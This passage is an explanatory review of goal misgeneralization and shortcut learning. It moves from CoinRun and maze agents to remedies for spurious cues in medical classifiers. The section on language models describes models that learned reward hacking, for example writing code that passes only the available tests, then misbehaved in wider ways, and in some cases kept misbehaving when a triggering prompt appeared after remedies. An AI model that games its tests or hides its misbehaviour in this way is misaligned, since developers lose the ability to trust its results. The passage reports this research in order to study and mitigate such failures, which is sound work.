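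The proof shows only what is possible, because real training methods favour some rules over others. It is hard to predict which rule an agent will adopt. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it followed colour rather than shape. But *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in similar mazes. The studies used different objects and training, so both results may be right, but a developer could not safely apply either to a new agent.

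The wrong goal becomes visible when the two rules lead to different behavior in a new setting. They need not agree perfectly in training, where collecting keys was never exactly the same as opening chests. As with the cows on sand, a few counterexamples may not be enough to make the model learn the intended rule.

### Does the agent have a goal?

Shortcut learning can have worse consequences in an agent than in a classifier, because each of the agent's actions affects which situation comes next. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states. An incompetent agent can also cause accidents, but it is less likely to get around obstacles to cause them. This argument depends on the agent actually pursuing a goal, which its behaviour in one game cannot establish.

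Langosco and colleagues propose a test. They compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if it were a "device", a fixed rule for reacting to what is in front of it:

average over possible rewards R of P(path | R) > average over possible devices d of P(path | d)

If this holds and the agent earns little of the intended reward, they count the failure as goal misgeneralization. They tried the test on paths they constructed on a small grid. A path that led to the goal's old location was about 8 million times as likely to have come from an agent pursuing some reward as from a device. A path that mostly wandered at random had a 7% chance of coming from an agent with a goal.

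The result depends on which devices the researchers consider. In the grid test, a device could sense only the type of square directly ahead. "Go right and jump over anything in the way" is also a fixed rule, and it describes much of what the CoinRun agent does. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the grid result doesn't settle whether the CoinRun agent is a device. The mouse more plausibly has a goal, because to reach the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze, it must sometimes move away from that corner to get around a wall.

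If the CoinRun agent has a goal, it is unclear what that goal is. During training, one part of its network chooses actions while another, the critic, estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave much higher estimates at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the agent kept running through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The agent's actions are consistent with a goal of moving right and the critic's estimates with a goal of reaching the wall, but neither is consistent with a goal of getting the coin.

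Brown and Young looked for consistency across many choices. They trained 108 agents to reach a single object in a maze, some of them in two stages with different objects. They then offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Training had never involved a choice between two objects, so the agents could have chosen haphazardly. The researchers instead found that they could give each object a score for a particular agent and predict its choices from

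P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's score is 2 points higher, the chance is 88%. In 89.73% of the pairs that the researchers had not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

This is good evidence that the agents' behaviour follows a pattern that carries over to new choices, but weaker evidence that they have a goal in any richer sense. A network that moved towards whichever object best matched a visual pattern would also choose consistently, without planning or representing an outcome. For these agents, "goal" is best read as a summary of behaviour that helps predict what they will do next.

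Shah and colleagues' definition avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require the model to represent a goal. But it is so broad that they also count a pneumonia X-ray classifier as a case of goal misgeneralization, although a classifier takes no actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) instead describes goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning but concerned with shortcut *reward functions*, meaning that the agent behaves as though it were maximising the wrong reward. This distinction is useful only where a reward describes the agent's behaviour better than a list of habits does.

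### Labels and rewards

A model can learn the wrong rule from a correct training signal, or it can fit a faulty signal exactly. The table gives an example of each failure for predictive models and for agents.

| | Correct training signal | Faulty training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | The labels are right, but the model uses grass to recognise cows | The label is medical cost, so the model ranks patients by cost instead of illness |
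| Agent | Only the coin earns a reward, but the agent runs to the end of the level | Convincing answers earn a reward, so the model learns to convince |

A spurious cue therefore corresponds to a misgeneralized goal, and a flawed label corresponds to a *misspecified reward*, one that doesn't capture what the developers want. The last example, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), is an experiment in which AI systems received feedback on their answers. They became more persuasive to the people judging them, but their answers were right no more often.

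Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent's score on its training reward can distinguish a misspecified reward from a misgeneralized goal. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but still scores highly, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly. The CoinRun agent has a misgeneralized goal, since its reward drops when the coin moves. By contrast, a system that learned to convince its evaluators would keep earning high marks from similar evaluators elsewhere. Similarly, external validation at a new hospital does not reveal a flawed label if that hospital uses the same label.

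An agent that hoards keys differs from a classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them, because keys are necessary for opening chests, while grass is irrelevant to what a cow is. The agent has overvalued a useful step, so its error doesn't come from a spurious cue as Steinmann and colleagues define the term.

It can also be unclear whether the reward was correct. In CoinRun, a program can calculate the reward wherever the coin lies. When people supply the reward by rating answers, they may not have rated any in the new situation, so what they would have preferred is a matter of opinion. Shah and colleagues treat InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, as an unclear case.

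An agent may also be able to interfere with its reward, whereas an image classifier can't change a photograph's label. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this reward tampering and suggests that it can count as a kind of goal misgeneralization. The paper also notes that an agent may misgeneralize a goal that the developer already specified badly, so finding one failure doesn't rule out the other.

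### Training on the levels that matter

Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner of 99% of mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner averages about 0.99, so training has little to correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if training stops within some margin of the best possible average reward, an agent that pursues the wrong goal can meet that standard when the share of levels that separate the wrong goal from the intended one is no larger than the margin.

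They propose training against *regret*, the gap between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. An adversary, a program that chooses the training levels, looks for levels where this gap is large. The aim is to find the policy that makes

the largest average regret over any choice of levels

as small as possible. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would pick mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the average regret would rise from 0.01 to 1. An adversary that looked only for low rewards could waste its time on mazes that nobody can solve, but these have no regret. The researchers prove that a policy within a small margin of the ideal stays within that margin of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels.

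In experiments with three games, between 0.001% and 10% of training levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. Ordinary training led to the wrong goal until the share of these levels reached about 10% in two games and 1% in the third, so the 2% that greatly helped in CoinRun is not enough in every game. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method tested was reliable at 1%, and some were reliable at lower shares.

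The best method worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it relied on a program that solved each level exactly to find the highest possible reward. Such a program is rarely available in practice. When the method had to estimate that reward from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests. High rewards were hard to get by chance in the levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated how much reward the agent was missing.

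These methods also need levels in which the goals lead to different behavior, and a correct reward for those levels. A game designer can move the cheese and know what the mouse should do, but a hospital has no comparable way to find out what would happen if it sent asthmatics home. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward may be wrong in rare cases its designers didn't anticipate.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards in the new setting. Their agent explored 50 CoinRun levels with the coin moved. A program compared these levels with the originals and produced two guesses about the true reward, and a person could then choose between pictures representing them. When the person chose the right guess, the agent trained further on the new levels and got the coin 71.70% of the time. When no one chose, it pursued a mixture of both guesses and got the coin 65.42% of the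 time.

Both figures improve on the ordinary agent's 59.13%, but the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem is too strong. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The better result also depended on a person indicating which goal was right, and even a single choice like this is information about the reward. The work comes from a company testing its own proprietary method on one game.

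### Language models

Goal misgeneralization is harder to identify in language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model, a prompt with worked examples of sums. In each example, the computer asked for two unknown values before giving the answer. When a new sum had no unknown values, Gopher still asked a needless question first. It may have learned the goal of asking questions, or it may have just copied the format of the examples.

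Another attempt was less successful. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a discussion of the paper, one of the researchers recalls testing whether a news-summarising model would invent facts when summarising essays that had none. It sometimes did, but it seemed to be doing "weird stuff" rather than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

More recent experiments involve models that learn *reward hacking*, getting a reward in a way the developers didn't intend. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the available tests and fails on everything else. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in a realistic training setting, where models that had learned reward hacking went on to misbehave seriously in other ways. The hacking suggests that the reward was misspecified, because cheating earned it. The wider misbehaviour looks more like misgeneralization,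 since the training had not directly rewarded it. But a tendency to misbehave is vaguer than a goal like running to the end of a level, and it is uncertain whether any single goal explains it.

One remedy is to ask for the bad behaviour during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, changed the training prompts to request, for example, code that works only on the given tests. In four settings, this made models less likely to learn the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing how well they learned the desired skills. A plausible explanation is that the cheating examples now also fit a harmless rule, "do what the prompt asks". Similarly, when the prompt in the 2025 reward-hacking experiment presented hacking as acceptable, the models still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

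However, that misbehaviour may only be hidden. *Inoculation Adapters* also cites 2026 work in which models still misbehaved after several remedies, including this one, when a prompt contained the right trigger. Prompts that resembled the training request in form could bring the behaviour back even if their literal meaning was harmless or the opposite of that request. The models may have learned "misbehave when the prompt looks like this", which fits the altered training examples as well as the harmless rule. Tests with only ordinary prompts would not show which of the two rules a model had learned.

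Developers also train language models in several stages, so they need to know whether a later stage replaces what the model learned in an earlier one. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents often continued to value features of their first object after training on a second one. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have. The XOR network behaved similarly when it learned the cue first and training then put little pressure on it to learn the intended rule.

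OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports nearly the opposite for a language model. Before the final stages of training, OpenAI trained the model on documents describing AI systems that behave badly. The model then behaved worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AI systems. OpenAI calls these early negative results. Together with the maze results, they suggest that whether the effects of early training last depends on the model and the training stages, so a developer would have to measure them for each system.

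Another option is to check individual steps with a process reward model, which scores each step of a model's reasoning as well as the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review, notes that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematics, where a checker can judge each step separately. The method has not been shown to detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective over a long task. Detection would be difficult with the CoinRun agent, for example, because every jump over an obstacle is a good move until the agent passes the coin.

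## Trials of remedies

Many remedies for classifiers give more weight to training examples in which the cue fails, much like moving the coin in some of CoinRun's training levels. They differ mainly in how much a developer has to know beforehand. Some require each training example to be labelled for whether the cue is present. Others need only a way to recognise the cue, and a few are meant for cases where nobody knows what the cue is.

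### Training for the worst group

Standard training, which researchers call empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model settings θ that

minimise Σ p_g × L_g(θ)

A group g is a combination of label and cue, such as cows on sand. L_g is the model's average error, or loss, in that group, and p_g is the group's share of the training examples. The sum of p_g L_g over all groups is the average loss over all the training examples, so a rare group hardly affects it.

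Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) looks instead for the settings that

minimise the largest L_g(θ)

On the original cow photographs, standard training would produce a model that uses the background rule, which makes fewer errors overall. But that rule is wrong about every cow on sand, while the shape rule is wrong about 7% of the animals in every group, so Group DRO would produce a model that uses the shape rule. To use Group DRO, the developers need to know the background of every training photograph.

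Group DRO gives each group a weight and raises the weight of groups with a high loss. This stops working if the network memorizes the rare examples, because once the training loss is close to zero in every group, Group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, an April 2026 comparison of remedies, includes a network trained in the standard way on pictures whose background brightness nearly always matched the label. The network classified every training picture correctly, even in the rarest groups, but got only 1.8% of new pictures right in its worst group.

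Sagawa and colleagues, who also made Waterbirds, combine Group DRO with strong weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small, and stop training early. They also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant. On Waterbirds, this term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Models usually generalise worse on small groups, so the term makes training fit those groups more closely.

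### Retraining the last layer

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, takes much less computation. It assumes that a network trained in the standard way has learned to detect both the bird and the background, and that only its last layer, which combines these features into an answer, relies too heavily on the background. Developers therefore retrain only that layer, using a small set with equally many examples from each group, so that the background no longer predicts the label.

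Kirichenko and colleagues reported results similar to Group DRO's with a balanced set a quarter the size of the original training set. They advise using examples that the network hasn't seen. The rarest group limits how large the set can be. A balanced set drawn from the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures could contain at most 224, because only 56 show waterbirds on land.

Delzer and Bender found that the method's success depended heavily on this set. In most of their tests, it had eight pictures per group, 32 in all, taken from the original training data. The network usually classified all of them correctly before retraining, so retraining barely changed it. In their test on ovarian follicles, the task was to judge a follicle's maturity, and its size was the misleading cue. The set had 93 pictures per group, and retraining the last layer raised accuracy in the worst group from 48.1% to 70.8%.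 Both figures are rough because the smallest group had only 117 pictures and most of them went into training.

The assumption about the earlier layers may also be wrong, since Tsoy and Konstantinov found some of the damage in layers that this method does not change.

### Removing a cue from inside the network

Developers who know the cue can sometimes remove it from the input, for example by cropping out the background. That isn't possible when the cue and the evidence are in the same place, as with the colour of a stained tissue sample. Two methods from the Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) family instead remove the cue from the network's internal activations.

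Both start with a sample of images from one class, some with the cue and some without. The developer compares the network's internal numbers for the two sets and finds the direction v in which they differ. Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then replaces the internal numbers a of every image with

a − v(v·a) + v(v·z)

where v has length 1 and z is the average for images without the cue. If the amount along v is about 5 in images with the cue and about 1 in the others, every image now gets about 1. The rest of the network can no longer tell the two kinds apart by that direction. But if the direction overlaps with something the model needs, such as the bird's outline, that information is lost too. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the numbers alone and retrains the network with a penalty for changing its answer along v.

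These methods require somebody to mark the cue in enough images to find its direction, though not to label every example. Developers must also choose which layer to intervene at, and Delzer and Bender found that the best layer differed even between two versions of the same dataset.

### When nobody knows the cue

A model's mistakes can help identify examples in which the cue fails. *Just Train Twice*, for example, first trains a weaker model, then gives the examples that model misclassified more weight when training the final one. On the cow photographs, the first model would mostly misclassify cows on sand and camels on grass. Its mistakes would also include blurred or mislabelled photographs, so the final model's training could end up concentrating on those.

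Another approach is to recover the groups automatically. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) makes a heat map for each image and sorts similar maps into clusters, so images on which the model relied on the background should end up together. Delzer and Bender got usable groups for only five of their nine datasets, and they usually had to draw the clusters by hand. In one dataset, where a watermark was the cue, only six of the 30 images that SpRAy put into a rare group belonged there.

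SpRAy sometimes grouped images by cues the researchers had not planned. In tissue images, it picked out a black bar that covered part of some pictures and happened to occur in only one class. That would be useful to a team looking for unknown shortcuts, but the goal here was to label a particular cue, and this grouping did not do that.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates new counterexamples. An image generator alters each picture just enough to change the model's answer, and a teacher judges whether the right answer has changed as well. If the generator turns the grass behind a cow into sand and the model's answer changes to "camel", the teacher still labels the picture "cow", and it goes into the training data with that label. This can work even if the original data contain no cows on sand, provided the generator can draw one convincingly.

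### Early claims and later comparisons

Papers that introduce remedies tend to compare them with only a few rivals, on datasets and settings that their authors chose. Independent researchers have since tested many methods under the same conditions, with less impressive results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that well-tuned standard training matched the specialised methods on DomainBed (2020), a benchmark for how well models cope with new kinds of data. A remedy's gain therefore means little unless the standard model was tuned just as carefully. Elaborate training may also be unnecessary when the groups in the data are known, because other work found that balancing the data across them could compete with it.

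Delzer and Bender tested conditions closer to those of a small medical project. Besides the follicles, they used artificial squares, two sets of celebrity faces, and tissue slides from two hospitals whose stains differed in colour. They made two versions of each of these four datasets, each with 1,000 images for training and validation. The rarest groups each had eight training images and two validation images. In one version, 98% of the images in each class had the cue value that went with that class. In the other, the cue was unbalanced in only one class.

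The table shows their average results, in percent. Every method that needed the true groups received them. The first column is the average accuracy over the four groups, with each group counted equally. The medical datasets are the follicles and the two versions of the tissue slides.

| Method | Average of groups, nine datasets | Worst group, nine datasets | Worst group, three medical datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
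| Standard training | 65 | 22 | 33 |
| Last-layer retraining | 69 | 36 | 51 |
| Group DRO | 71 | 48 | 65 |
| P-ClArC | 75 | 48 | 65 |
| RR-ClArC | 79 | 61 | 63 |
| CFKD | 84 | 63 | 50 |

CFKD came first overall, with the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets, and RR-ClArC came second. But on the medical datasets, CFKD had the lowest worst-group accuracy of the five remedies. On one version of the tissue slides, it reduced worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They say it is hard for anyone without a pathologist's knowledge to judge whether an altered tissue image is realistic.

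There are reasons to distrust the overall ranking. Bender helped develop CFKD. For last-layer retraining, Delzer and Bender reused pictures that the network had already memorised, and they applied Group DRO, which normally trains a model from the start, to one that was already biased. They chose these conditions so that every method would start from the same model, and they acknowledge that this probably weakened last-layer retraining.

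CFKD can do without a label for the cue because someone who already knows the right answers checks its work. In place of a human expert, it used a second model trained on a version of the data with balanced groups, which none of the other methods had. A hospital would have to employ an actual expert to review about 4,000 altered images for a dataset of this size.

The study trained only one starting model per dataset, all of the same design, so differences of a point or two could easily come from the random seed. When a rare group has two validation images, a model's measured accuracy on it can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes it hard to choose between settings. For the follicles, the researchers used the validation images to choose a version of P-ClArC that averaged 76.6% over the groups on the test set, when another version they had tried would have averaged 81.1%.

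The most reliable result is that nearly every remedy improved on standard training when the correlation was this strong. It is much less clear which remedy a developer should choose, and the best choice probably depends on the cue and the number of available counterexamples.

### Cutting down the training data

Developers often train on a selected part of their data to save computing time, and the selection can strengthen or weaken a shortcut. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on ten datasets with known spurious cues, using five ways to score the examples and several rules for choosing among them.

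Even selecting training pictures at random can reduce worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, it fell substantially with very small random subsets, while average accuracy stayed high. A random tenth of the training pictures contains only about 24 of the 240 counterexamples, so a model has few to learn from.

Other selection methods score each example by how hard it is. Some train a model on all the data and then measure, for instance, the model's error on each example or how often its prediction switched from right to wrong during training. These scores partly pick out the counterexamples, because a model that relies on the background tends to misclassify them. A team that kept the easy examples would therefore tend to discard the pictures it most needed.

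Scores based on how unusual an image looks to an existing network carried less of this risk. On a dataset of cars in which accompanying objects were the cue, one such score was barely better than random ordering at finding counterexamples, with an average precision of 5.2% against 5.0%, so selecting images by it would leave the proportion of counterexamples roughly unchanged.

Keeping only the hardest training examples can raise the share of counterexamples even when no one knows the cue, but Dharmasiri and colleagues found that a less biased subset did not reliably produce a more robust model. One likely reason is that examples can be hard for other reasons, such as a blurred picture or a wrong label, so the subset would also contain a larger share of pictures from which the model learns nothing useful.

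### Auditing the data before training

A team can also look for likely shortcuts before it trains a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method developed at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA. It extends the approach of *Data AUDIT* (2023) beyond medical images to text and tables.

G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute A, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label Y:

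utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. With equal numbers of cows and camels, H(Y) is one bit. Knowing the background of the original cow photographs reduces the uncertainty to 0.29 bits, so the background's utility is 0.71. The method also adjusts this score for chance and for the number of categories.

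An attribute with high utility is harmless if the model can't infer it. The second score, detectability, therefore measures how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the image or other input. If cancer is more common in older patients, a model could predict age partly by recognising cancer. When the label affects the input, as a disease affects a photograph, G-AUDIT trains a separate predictor for each label, so each predictor must distinguish older from younger patients with the same diagnosis.

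Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with malignant or benign as the label. They left out images with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
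| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The highest-risk attributes, image size and year, are unrelated to the patient and probably indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the predictor must have used other traces of the original size.

If a two-valued cue and the label are both evenly split, a cue with a utility of only 0.05 matches the label about 63% of the time. The photoacoustic models had already begun to treat two devices differently at roughly that strength. The comparison is only approximate, because year and image size have more than two values.

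To estimate the possible damage, the team added an artificial mark to the images and varied how closely it matched the diagnosis. They then trained models and tested them on images in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility equaled that measured for year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since the mark was perfectly visible and no clinic's camera would produce misleading cues for every patient.

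An attribute can have high utility and high detectability without being a shortcut. The irregular edge of a melanoma would score high on both, and a model should use it. A low-utility attribute can still mark a group for which the model works less well. Skin colour did not predict the diagnosis in this collection, but a model could still do worse on dark skin if it was trained on few examples of it.

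In the medical records the team audited, a harmless-looking attribute could stand in for a sensitive one. The clinical department was more useful than race or sex for recognising two of the three kinds of stigmatising language tested in doctors' notes. But one department treated only women, and about 95% of another's patients were Black, so a model that relied on department could still treat patients differently by sex or race.

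The audit also found that many of the most detectable attributes in intensive-care data were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Like the blood culture orders in the sepsis example, a missing measurement may reveal what staff thought of the patient's condition.

### Cues that nobody recorded

G-AUDIT can score only attributes that somebody recorded, so it can report no risks even when the photographs contain some. For example, if doctors placed a small ruler beside lesions that worried them, the ruler would be easy to see in the photograph and would predict cancer. But the ISIC audit had no column for rulers, or for the surgical ink that misled an earlier skin cancer classifier.

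Drenkow and colleagues say their procedure, G-AUDIT, would automatically detect shortcuts such as the chest drains in X-rays. That claim is too strong for the NIH X-rays, because G-AUDIT could have scored the drains only after Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had labelled them.

A recorded attribute can sometimes reveal an unrecorded one. If only one clinic used rulers and its camera produced unusually large images, image size would look suspicious, and someone who examined the large images would probably notice the rulers. But if doctors everywhere used rulers for worrying lesions, neither the year nor the image size would reveal them.

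### When the cue was useful

Balancing the groups can make a model less accurate wherever the correlation still holds. Suppose that a fifth of the cow photographs are too blurred to show the animal, and that the animal's shape is enough to identify it in the rest. A model that uses the background to classify the blurred photographs will be right about 99% of the time on the original mix of backgrounds. A model trained on balanced backgrounds can only guess on the blurred ones, so it will be right about 90% of the time. But for cows on sand, the first model will be right 80% of the time and the second 90%.

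The first model suits a setting where the correlation is sure to last. The second is safer if the backgrounds may change or if mistakes about the rare group are especially harmful.

In that example, the loss is unavoidable because the blurred pictures contain no other evidence. A remedy can also lose accuracy because it works badly. In Delzer and Bender's tests on one version of the artificial squares, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%. But their group averages imply that it would classify at most 72% of pictures correctly in the original mix, on which the uncorrected model had scored 97.5% in validation. The brightness of the small square fully determined the answer, so a model could in principle have done well in every group. CFKD came close, with 88.3% accuracy in its worst group.

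### Remedies that keep the wrong label

Group DRO, last-layer retraining and the ClArC methods all treat the recorded label as correct. In the invented hospital where group B receives 30% less care, the model that predicts cost perfectly has no error in either group, so group DRO would have no error to reduce. Retraining the last layer on equal numbers of patients from both groups would produce the same predictions.

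G-AUDIT would also measure utility against the medical bills. It might identify group membership as a risk, since membership predicts cost and other inputs can reveal it. Removing those inputs would help in this case, but the audit would present the problem as a suspicious input, and a team could fix that input without asking whether cost was the right thing to predict. In the health-cost audit, Obermeyer and colleagues made the bigger correction by training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of cost.

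CFKD is a partial exception, because its teacher supplies new labels for the altered images. A teacher who judged how ill patients were, rather than what they would cost, could correct some of the error. But the original examples would keep their old labels, so relabelling all the patients would be simpler.

Balancing the data also cannot replace the missing outcome in the asthma case. If the hypothetical hospital resampled its records so that asthmatics died as often as other patients, a model trained on them would do no better than one in which an editor had set the asthma term to zero. The trained model would still underestimate the risk of sending asthmatics home.
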